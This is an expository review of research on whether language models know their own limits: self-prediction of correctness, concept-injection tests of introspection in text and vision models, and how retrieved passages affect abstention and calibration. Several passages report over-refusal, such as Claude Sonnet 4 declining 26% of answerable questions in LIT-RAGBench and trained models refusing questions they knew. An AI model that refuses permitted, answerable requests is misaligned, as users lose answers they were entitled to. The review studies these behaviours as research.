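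If models can predict their own performance, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions that Claude predicts it can answer and Gemini predicts it can't. Moran and Whiting measured this relationship for every pair of models with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even this weak relationship disappeared among models of similar accuracy. A strong model that usually predicts success and a weak one that usually predicts failure will produce a positive τ even if neither can tell which questions it will get right.

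One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that persisted among equally accurate models. But the relationship was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one that doesn't reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models also predicted a model's success better than 20 repeated judgements by the model itself. In the seventh, the two were practically equal.

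The yes/no format can't show that one model is much surer than another when both say yes, so the test could easily miss a weak signal.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations as it read the question or a different model's. Across all the questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. This agrees with *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), in which a predictor trained on many models' records was no worse at predicting other models' correctness than its own.

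But the three main models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When two models usually succeed and fail together, a probe that detects one model's success will also predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the probe on the model's own activations beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe and a perfect one. If the outside probe had an AUROC of 0.50, for example, the model's own would have about 0.525. On mathematical questions, the model's own activations gave no advantage.

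This test favours the model's own activations. On these questions the other model always has the opposite result, so any sign of that model's own success in its activations will mislead the outside probe, which would exaggerate the 5%. But this could only happen if a model's activations contain information specific to that model, so the bias itself supports the conclusion.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses games instead of self-reports. In one game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering a question itself or passing it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could measure how well their decisions matched their earlier results after controlling for visible cues such as topic, length and rated difficulty. Many models did better than chance, but no partial correlation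 exceeded about 0.3. Their decisions matched more closely with how undecided they had been between the answer options, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best case.

Visible cues often influenced decisions as much as this internal signal did, and nearly 30% of the cues that had an influence pushed decisions in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, passed on questions with numeric answers although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised its team's score above that of the better of the two players. In a second game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to give a different one. Even the best models changed their answers at most about half as often as they should have.

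These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measure different things. Moran and Whiting tested what models say before they try a task, and Kim and Moon likewise found almost nothing specific to the model in such statements. The definition of individuated metacognition also excludes anything a model learns by attempting the task, including its answer probabilities. Ashuach and colleagues found a small private signal in activations, which a model can have without stating it.

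The results from the games and the yes/no questions truly conflict, because both measure what a model does before answering. Ackerman controlled for visible cues but not for other models' accuracy, so some of his correlation could reflect difficulty that all models share and that topic and length don't capture. Controlling for the other models' results, as Kim and Moon did, would show how much of the correlation comes from self-knowledge.

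Findings about activations also appear to conflict. Kim and Moon trained probes on three models' activations from before any solving began and found nothing about a model's weaknesses that other models' activations didn't also show. But they trained the probes on only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions at a time, while most of the factual and mathematical datasets had about 10,000 questions. The probes could easily have missed a signal as small as the one in factual recall.

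None of the three text studies used images, so it is unclear which of their results would apply to perception. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the private signal in factual questions comes from differences in what models have memorized, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in the problem itself. Blur is like the difficulty of a mathematics problem because any observer can see it. Misreading a sharp photo may be more like a gap in memory, because one model can misread a digit that another reads correctly. Testing probes on photos where two models disagree would show whether the model that is wrong has any private signal of its error.

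## Telling what was seen from what was planted in the model's activations

When a model says it isn't sure it read a digit correctly, the remark is hard to check because nobody has a separate record of the state it describes. In **concept injection**, a researcher adds a known concept to the model's activations, asks whether the model notices anything, and checks the reply against what was added. If the prompt also includes an image, the researcher can test whether the model mistakes the added concept for something in the picture.

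### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a procedure that most later studies have followed:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread", record its activations just before it replies, and subtract the average activations for many other words. The difference is a direction that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. Then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
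3. On injection trials, add a multiple of the direction at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model says yes, names the concept, and says yes before it mentions the concept.

The order in step 4 matters because a model steered towards bread tends to write about bread, and it could then infer the steering from its own words, as an outsider could. The same operation made models abstain more often on cut-off videos, but here the question is whether the model can detect the steering.

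Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, and not merely be more likely to say "bread". Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this last condition directly. A "yes" to the yes/no question is indirect evidence for it, since being more likely to say "bread" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes".

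### Claude's reports in text-only tests

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 control trials. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result. Random directions had to be much stronger before the model reported any, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100.

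Some of the failures resemble perceptual errors. After a strong injection of "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it were there. In another trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. One prompt then asked the model which word it was thinking about, and another asked it to repeat the sentence. All the models did both tasks correctly much more often than chance, so the injected concept had not simply overwritten the text. But no model had to distinguish the injected concept from the sentence in a single reply.

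Opus 4.1 was the newest Claude model in these tests, and evidence on more recent models from other developers is less direct. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) injected words into Mamba-3 and Nemotron, then started each model's reply with a sentence that said yes and stopped just before naming the injected word. Mamba-3's most likely next word was the injected one in 49 of 101 cases, and Nemotron's in 93 of 99. As the paper points out, this doesn't show that either model would have noticed the injection without being given the "yes".

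### Six models look at a picture

Psychologists use the term **reality monitoring** for telling what one has perceived from what one has imagined. A person has trouble with it when they are unsure whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the idea in a 1981 article.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six vision-language models could tell what they saw from what was planted in their activations. The researchers show the model either a plain grey image or a picture of one object, and sometimes inject an unrelated concept. The prompt explains that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then names the main object it sees in one word, answers yes or no to whether a thought was injected, and names the thought in one word. A reply is correct if the model answers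 yes, names the concept as the thought and doesn't also name it as the object.

The researchers add the concept at one layer, from the start of the model's answer onwards:

h ← h + α × |h| × v

Here h is the activation at a token, |h| is its length, and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. With α = 0.2, the added vector is 20% as long as the original activation. They used 150 easy-to-picture concepts, such as "pizza" and "lighthouse". They chose the layer and strength using 50 of them and tested on the other 100.

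Gemma-3-27B did best. With a grey image, it reported an injection on 44.7% of trials and gave a fully correct reply on 34.7%. On the 100 concepts kept for testing, 33.0% of its replies were correct. It reported an injection on 3 of the 972 trials without one (0.3%), and never when the injection was a random direction of the same relative strength.

The most important control checks whether injection merely makes the concept's name more likely. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the same injections but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. These are the results for all six models:

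| Model | Reports an injection | Names the exact word as a thought | Names it as the first word that comes to mind | Fully correct, grey image | Fully correct, another object visible | Says it sees the concept, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 34.7% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
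| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | – | 6.7% | 16.0% | 48.7% |

Only Gemma names the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word. LLaVA didn't follow the format of the second prompt, so its answers to the two prompts can't be compared.

Gemma's advantage on the question about thoughts over the first-word prompt may be somewhat smaller than 31.3% against 3.3%. The researchers picked the layer and strength that gave the best results for the question about thoughts, and the first-word prompt might do better at a different setting. Asking for the first word that comes to mind also invites associations, such as "loyalty" for "dog". The gap is still large with looser matching, which accepts some associations, at 34.7% for the question about thoughts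 and 15.3% for the first-word prompt.

### When a planted concept is reported as seen

Gemma's success depends on no other object being in view. When the image showed an unrelated object, its correct replies fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, or 4 of 150. It usually still named the visible object correctly, but it reported an injection on only 15.3% of trials. Real photographs also lowered correct replies, from 41.7% to 1.9%. Injecting slightly earlier, at layer 33 instead of 37, kept the reporting rate at about 45% with an object in view, but Gemma named both the object and the injected thought correctly on only 9% of trials.

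Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested where in the model the picture interferes by replacing its activations with those of the grey image from a given layer onwards. Starting at layer 15 brought correct replies back to 33.3%. Starting at layer 25 no longer helped, and Gemma's replies reported seeing the injected concept on 69% to 77% of trials. It seems that by layer 25 the activations already represent the image as showing an object, and the injected concept then supplies the object's identity.

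Stronger injections should make a thought easier to notice, but they also made Gemma more likely to report it as something it saw. With a grey image, Gemma never said it saw the injected concept at an injection strength of α = 0.1, but it did so on 22.7% of trials at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4.

Small changes to the prompt matter about as much. Without the sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image, correct replies fell to 10.0%, and Gemma said it saw the concept on 65% of trials. Correct replies fell to zero when the prompt asked about injection before asking what was visible, and also when it used an introduction adapted from Lindsey's prompt.

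In some of these failures, the model still has the information but doesn't report it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a direction at a later layer that separates replies leaning towards "yes" from those leaning towards "no". When they added it under the prompt that asked about injection first, 38.7% of replies were correct, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images, so Gemma had the right content but hadn't been reporting it. Under the prompt adapted from Lindsey, the same direction raised "yes" answers to 39% but correct replies only to 2.7%, because Gemma still said that it saw the concept in the picture.

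Pictures can also produce false reports of injected thoughts. When the prompt was paraphrased and nothing was injected, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the object pictures, usually one associated with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple.

The researchers also computed concept directions from pictures and added them to the visual tokens at layer 21. Gemma then reported seeing the concept on 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection on at most 2%. When they added random disturbances in the same place, it reported an injection on up to 46% of trials. Gemma can therefore detect that something is wrong with its visual tokens, but it rarely does so when the change represents a recognizable object.

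This may not count as a failure of reality monitoring. If the visual tokens carry the pattern that a pizza normally produces, the later layers receive much the same information as they would from a photo of a pizza. "I see a pizza" is then a fair description of what reached those layers, even though it is false about the photo. The thoughts injected at the answer are a cleaner test because they never passed through the image.

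The same injections affect ordinary descriptions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs and injected an object that wasn't in them. Without injection, no caption mentioned the object. Injecting the object at the answer made it appear in 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. Adding its visual direction to the visual tokens made it appear in 87%. In one case, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

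When asked directly whether the absent object was in the image, however, Gemma said yes for only 12% to 19% of the photographs with injection, compared with 7% without. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues see this as a warning that yes/no tests miss errors that appear in captions. A separate yes/no question might also expose many of the false captions. But in this experiment, Gemma answered the yes/no question without writing a caption first. A model that has just written "pizzas" may well stand by it, as Qwen did when Ding and colleagues asked it to check its own wrong answers.

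Another test suggests that Gemma can compare an answer with the picture when asked. Lindsey had inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's response and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident, but accepted it more often if Lindsey had also injected "bread" into its earlier activations. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried this on Gemma with images. Gemma rejected wrong object names in 99% of trials, and injection led it to accept at most 1.3% of them. It probably judged whether the word fit the picture, which is sensible but isn't introspection.

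### A stricter test of introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score on Lindsey's test wouldn't establish introspection. Concept injection meets one of their two conditions, privileged access, because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. The other condition is second-order computation, where the report must come from a representation of the model's own state as a state. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only the second will look as if it detects the first.

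To separate the effects of a prompt from those of an injection, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt. They told the model, in about 20 different ways, that it was obsessed with a concept and had to talk about it. In one version of the test, the model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 10.9% of the trials with a real one and on 48.5% of those with only a manipulated prompt. It made no false reports on ordinary control trials.

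The 10.9% may understate what Gemma can do, because Singh and colleagues tried seven layers but not layer 37, where Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues got their best results. The choice of layer doesn't affect the 48.5%, because those trials involved no injection.

A second version of the test added a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. Gemma failed this version too. These are the answers from Llama-3.1-70B with one of the two wordings:

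| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama often noticed real injections, but it attributed them to the prompt almost as often as it correctly identified them. It claimed an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers gave some information. The manipulated prompt obviously pushes a concept, yet Llama answered "nothing" 55% of the time (last row). Some of its errors therefore come from doing this task badly in general and are weak evidence about introspection.

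Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, the label described how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a contradicting claim in the prompt. Llama-3-70B predicted this label for the learned fact with 46% accuracy and Gemma-3-27B with 48%. A simple classifier that saw only the input representations of two names from the question reached 50% and 57%, respectively. Success on that task therefore doesn't require privileged access.

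They don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they say a model could probably learn to pass their three-way test. Passing would still not prove second-order computation, since a model could learn to recognize the signature of an injection without representing its own state. Better evidence would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that differs from a simple cue such as unusually large activations, and that the model uses to adjust its confidence or hedge.

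### Evidence for a real detection mechanism

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts in text-only tests. The study broke the model's MLP blocks down into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern, and found "gate" features that normally push the answer towards "No". An injected concept activates many weaker features in the layers just after the injection, and together these suppress the gates.

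Interventions support this account. Restoring the most important gates to their normal activity during injections lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting these gates to their suppressed values without an injection raised reports of an injection to as much as 25.1%. A single direction that promotes "yes" wouldn't explain the results, because for 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two concepts and its opposite.

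This ability comes from training after the base model is complete. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies taught models to tell the difference. Training also seems to make Gemma report fewer injections than it could. Removing the direction responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a small trained correction to the original model raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

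Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, also found a signal that usually doesn't appear in the model's answer. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored. Its probability of saying yes was 0.3%, even though its middle layers strongly favoured "yes". Adding a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate.

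These studies show that detection is more than a tendency to answer yes. They don't settle the dispute with Singh and colleagues, because a circuit that collects signs of disturbance and switches off a default "No" could also be a general detector of irregularity. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have shown second-order monitoring.

Another kind of evidence comes from models that predict their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning first, a particular word of their own reply or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. The models also had to recognize which prompt had produced a reply and guess a secret word from their own clues. A model generally did better at these tasks on its own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

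This is some evidence of privileged access, whereas Kim and Moon found almost no model-specific knowledge in predictions about visual tasks. The two results are compatible because a model can predict the third word of its reply by starting to compute the reply, but to predict that it will misread a receipt, it would also have to know what the receipt says. Naphade and colleagues define introspection on activations as a separate ability and do not test it.

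### Noticing something without knowing what

A model may also detect an injection without identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the best layer for detection, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

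"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, at 74.8% of Qwen's and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas guesses based on partial access to the injected concept should tend to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then make up its content, and that steering produces the correct names.

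Their second experiment supports this. They made the model say the concept's name before the question, which raised correct identification by up to 17.7 points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4. Identification also dropped sharply when they stopped injecting the concept before the model began its reply.

Their controls are a reason for some caution about detection too. At many layers, injected models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands. The Llama result is also disputed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no successes in 400 trials. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama needed stronger injections than Qwen, so differences in injection strength may explain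 the conflict.

Among the vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B fits the pattern well. It reported 61.3% of injections and named 3.3% of the concepts exactly. Gemma seems to be an exception, since it correctly named the concept in more than three-quarters of the injections it reported. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept injecting the concept while Gemma wrote its answer. After Gemma wrote "yes" and had to give a word, the injection could have pushed it towards the right one. The control that asked for any word only partly addresses this worry, because its prompt didn't ask for the name of an injected concept. Stopping the injection after "yes" would be a better test.

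If a model reliably noticed that something had gone wrong when it read a smeared receipt, its warning could be useful even if it didn't identify the wrong digit, because the user could then check the total.

### Misreadings that nobody planted

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way as the ones they produced. Their rates depend on the intervention strength they chose, so the rates don't show how often models confuse the two sources in normal use. The experiments are still relevant to two kinds of natural error.

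A model may fill a gap with what it expects, as with the partly illegible "Dosage" on a medicine bottle, and report the result as something it read. This resembles mistaking an injected thought for something seen. Gemma made this second mistake on 22.7% of trials when shown only grey, even though the prompt had told it that thoughts and images were separate.

In the other case, the model misreads a sharp image, for instance by taking a 1 for a 7. The later layers may then receive nearly the same activations as they would from a real 7. The closest experiment injected visual directions into the visual tokens, and Gemma reported random disturbances but hardly ever a recognizable object. A detector that responds to incoherent activity would miss a well-formed wrong digit. If the model was uncertain between 1 and 7, its answer probability could still reveal the problem, but using that signal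 doesn't require an ability to detect injections.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a text-only study, also suggests that reading is the weak step. Models had to say whether they had been given a word or had generated it themselves. They always recognized their own words, which were still in the conversation. With supplied words, accuracy ranged from about chance to 100%, and misreading was a main cause of errors. When the models read a supplied word correctly, they nearly always got its source right too.

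Because the mechanistic study and the image experiments both used Gemma-3-27B, researchers could directly test whether the gate features respond to natural errors. They could show the model sharp receipts, ask whether it has misread anything, and compare gate activity for totals it read correctly and totals it misread. If the gates were suppressed more often for the misread totals, the mechanism that detects injections would also be responding to misreadings. If there were no difference, even a model that reports every injection might give no warning about a misread total.

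## Judging whether retrieved documents contain the answer

A system that answers from documents can search for more evidence, unlike a model that is given only one blurred photo. In **retrieval-augmented generation**, a program splits documents into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and puts the best few into the prompt for the model to use in its answer.

A model answering from retrieved documents has to judge whether each passage is relevant, whether the passages together contain enough to answer, and whether it has read them correctly. Suppose someone asks when Ana Ruiz became mayor of her town, and the right answer is 1998. A passage saying that she ran for mayor in 1994 is relevant but insufficient. If a passage gives 1998 and the model writes 1989, the model has misread it. But if the only passage says that she became mayor in 1994, all three judgments can be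 right and the answer will still be wrong, because the passage is about the right person and gives a year, which the model copies accurately. Only another document or the model's own knowledge could reveal the mistake.

*VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents, giving them either exactly the pages they need or the top three pages from a search. When the search found every needed page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the exact pages. When it missed one, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, scored 20 to 26 points lower even when the search found every needed page, and in 87% of those errors they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. For the strongest models, then, most of the loss comes from insufficient evidence. The scores don't show whether the models noticed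 that a page was missing.

### What counts as sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for naming his country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage mentions that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the passage with the wrong year for Ana Ruiz would count as sufficient. Joren and colleagues chose this definition because a working system has no answer key to check against.

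Sufficiency in this sense is fairly easy to judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer matched the labels in 81%, and this method requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

The models of the time still often answered when the context was insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is appropriate because the documents answered some of the questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Vision-language models show a similar tendency. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested ten of them with only the text or only the image and found that their default answer was that the input was sufficient.

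Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would also be a mistake, because the models in Joren and colleagues' tests got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Sometimes they answered from training, filled in one missing fact, or guessed correctly between two options. The researchers combined the sufficiency label with the model's own rating of its answer to decide which answers to keep. For Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several passages, the combination raised accuracy among the kept answers by more than 10 points at the strictest thresholds. Adding the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy on a harder set, where Gemma got only 18% right.

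### Passages that spoil known answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, controlled the mix of passages directly. A helpful passage contains the answer. The unhelpful ones came from a search for text that resembles the question, so they look relevant. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question and used agreement among them as one measure of confidence and the model's stated confidence as another. The table gives the average Brier score, for which lower is better:

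| Passages in the prompt | Llama, English: agreement | Llama, English: stated | Qwen, Chinese: agreement | Qwen, Chinese: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

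One helpful passage makes a large difference. Four more help Llama but hurt Qwen. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to whether the knowledge is available. However, a model that is always 100% confident and right 97.4% of the time would also get a Brier score of 0.026, so the low scores may mostly reflect how easy a question is when its answer is in the prompt. They also leave out every question the model declined.

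The effect of unhelpful passages is clearer on questions that Qwen2.5-7B can usually answer without any documents. This is what happened to those questions:

| Passages in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| 10 unhelpful | 14.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize the unnecessary refusals, but nearly half of the loss comes from additional wrong answers, where the model stopped using knowledge it had.

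Larger and newer models can also fail to give answers they know when documents are added, partly because of how the prompt is written. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) got 83.7% of questions right with no documents. With three true but off-topic passages, it declined all 147 times. It had been told to answer only from the context, so these refusals show that it followed instructions and are weak evidence about whether it could recognize what it knew. In *MuninAI* (2026), adding the top five search results lowered the scores of Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-20b by 0.18 to 0.31 compared with no documents. The Qwen models declined because the retrieved abstracts didn't contain a value, while gpt-oss-20b usually failed by ending its turn without a final answer, as it did on 162 of 199 questions.

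Training can reduce the harm that unhelpful passages do, or make it worse. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. Given ten unhelpful passages, the model then declined 67.8% of the questions it knew the answers to. This fell to 27.0% when the training examples also contained unhelpful passages and the target was the correct answer wherever the model knew it. The share of all questions handled properly, by a right answer or a justified refusal, rose from 29.0% to 62.0%. With one helpful passage in the prompt, though, the same training lowered that share from 86.3% to 78.7%.

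Another remedy compares the model's confidence with and without the documents. If the model is confident enough without them, the system uses the answer it gave without them. Otherwise, the change in confidence indicates whether the documents helped, and the system declines only if neither source seems good enough. With ten unhelpful passages, the untrained model declined 28.2% of the known questions under this method, compared with 77.0% under a single confidence threshold.

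### How passages change stated confidence

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such passages affect the confidence stated by four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With three passages from an ordinary search, the models' average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58. To find out why, they gave two of the models one helpful passage, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be irrelevant, related but uninformative, or contradictory.

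Irrelevant and uninformative passages raised the models' stated confidence, although they added no evidence for the answer. They also made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. With contradictory passages, average confidence stayed about the same as with the helpful passage alone, but ECE rose more than with any other kind of passage. The small vision-language models showed a similar pattern in fog. The increase in confidence from irrelevant and uninformative passages is a different problem, because only the amount of text has changed. Text that accompanies a photo might also raise confidence, but the false-caption tests by Oamen and colleagues didn't measure it.

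Liu and colleagues propose three rules:

1. If the passages contradict each other, the model should give the answer and the confidence it would have given without documents.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, its answer and confidence should be the same as if they weren't there.
3. If no passage helps, it should again rely on its own knowledge.

Under these rules, a model doesn't simply lower its confidence but bases it on the evidence that remains after setting aside the unreliable passages. For an obscure question, this will usually mean low confidence. A drawback of the first rule is that a model that could work out which of two passages is right would still have to ignore both.

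To teach the rules, the researchers had each model judge every passage, judge the passages as a group, and then give an answer and its confidence. They sampled several replies per question and kept those that judged the passages correctly, applied the right rule and gave the confidence closest to the outcome. About 2,000 of these replies served as training examples. The table shows averages over four sets of questions:

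| Model | ECE: untrained → rules in prompt → trained | AUROC: untrained → rules in prompt → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 → 0.314 → 0.266 | 0.605 → 0.667 → 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 → 0.323 → 0.264 | 0.730 → 0.697 → 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 → 0.373 → 0.311 | 0.657 → 0.615 → 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 → 0.388 → 0.344 | 0.654 → 0.571 → 0.723 |

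Stating the rules in the prompt lowered ECE even without training, and for Llama it gave two-thirds of the full gain. But in three of the models it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and only training improved both ECE and this separation. Training on the answers and confidence values without the written judgments raised ECE in the two DeepSeek models, so the judgments seem to matter. The gains carried over to passages from a different search method, but an ECE of 0.26 or more is still poor.

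The training examples with false passages always included the helpful passage too, so the model could detect a contradiction. When the only passage gives the wrong year for Ana Ruiz, no other passage contradicts it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests nearly this case by replacing the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and concludes that prompting small models to abstain doesn't work. Whether they should be expected to abstain is debatable, because a model that hasn't learned the year has no basis for doubting the passage.

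Visible contradictions are easier to catch, but models that catch them may be too cautious when the sources do contain the answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction between sources and declined to answer, while many other models relied on one source. But Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 26% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

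### Noticing what has been left out

To judge that documents are insufficient, a model has to notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of this by giving models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. A short program could do this task perfectly. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code.

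The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on the F1 score, which penalizes both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. It scored 95 on numbers, 87 on poems and 31 on code. When the task was to find inserted foreign lines instead of removed ones, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the operation by which a model looks up earlier tokens. It finds a token by matching that token's key, and a deleted line leaves no tokens and so no keys to match. In support of this, marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3. But the marker also shows where to look, which would help a person too. The complete document also still contains the deleted lines, so the model could go through it line by line and search for each line in the copy.

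These scores are now old. In June 2026, models from 2025 still led the leaderboard on the benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page on a benchmark-results site, lists a system from May 2026 that has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code to make the comparison. The system scores 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code changes. An old model with a suitable tool can therefore solve most of the task, at least when it has the complete document.

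In practice there is usually no complete copy to compare with. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI evaluation, made pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight versions of a judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

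Changing the procedure helped more than rewording the question. Fox and colleagues had the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, while the best of the original scoring judges caught 8.3% with 6.5%. This supports the attention hypothesis better than the markers do, because the list gives the model something to look for without revealing where the gap is. However, the original judges worked without reasoning. A Gemini model whose reasoning couldn't be switched off caught about 20% using one of the original prompts, with at most 3.6% false alarms.

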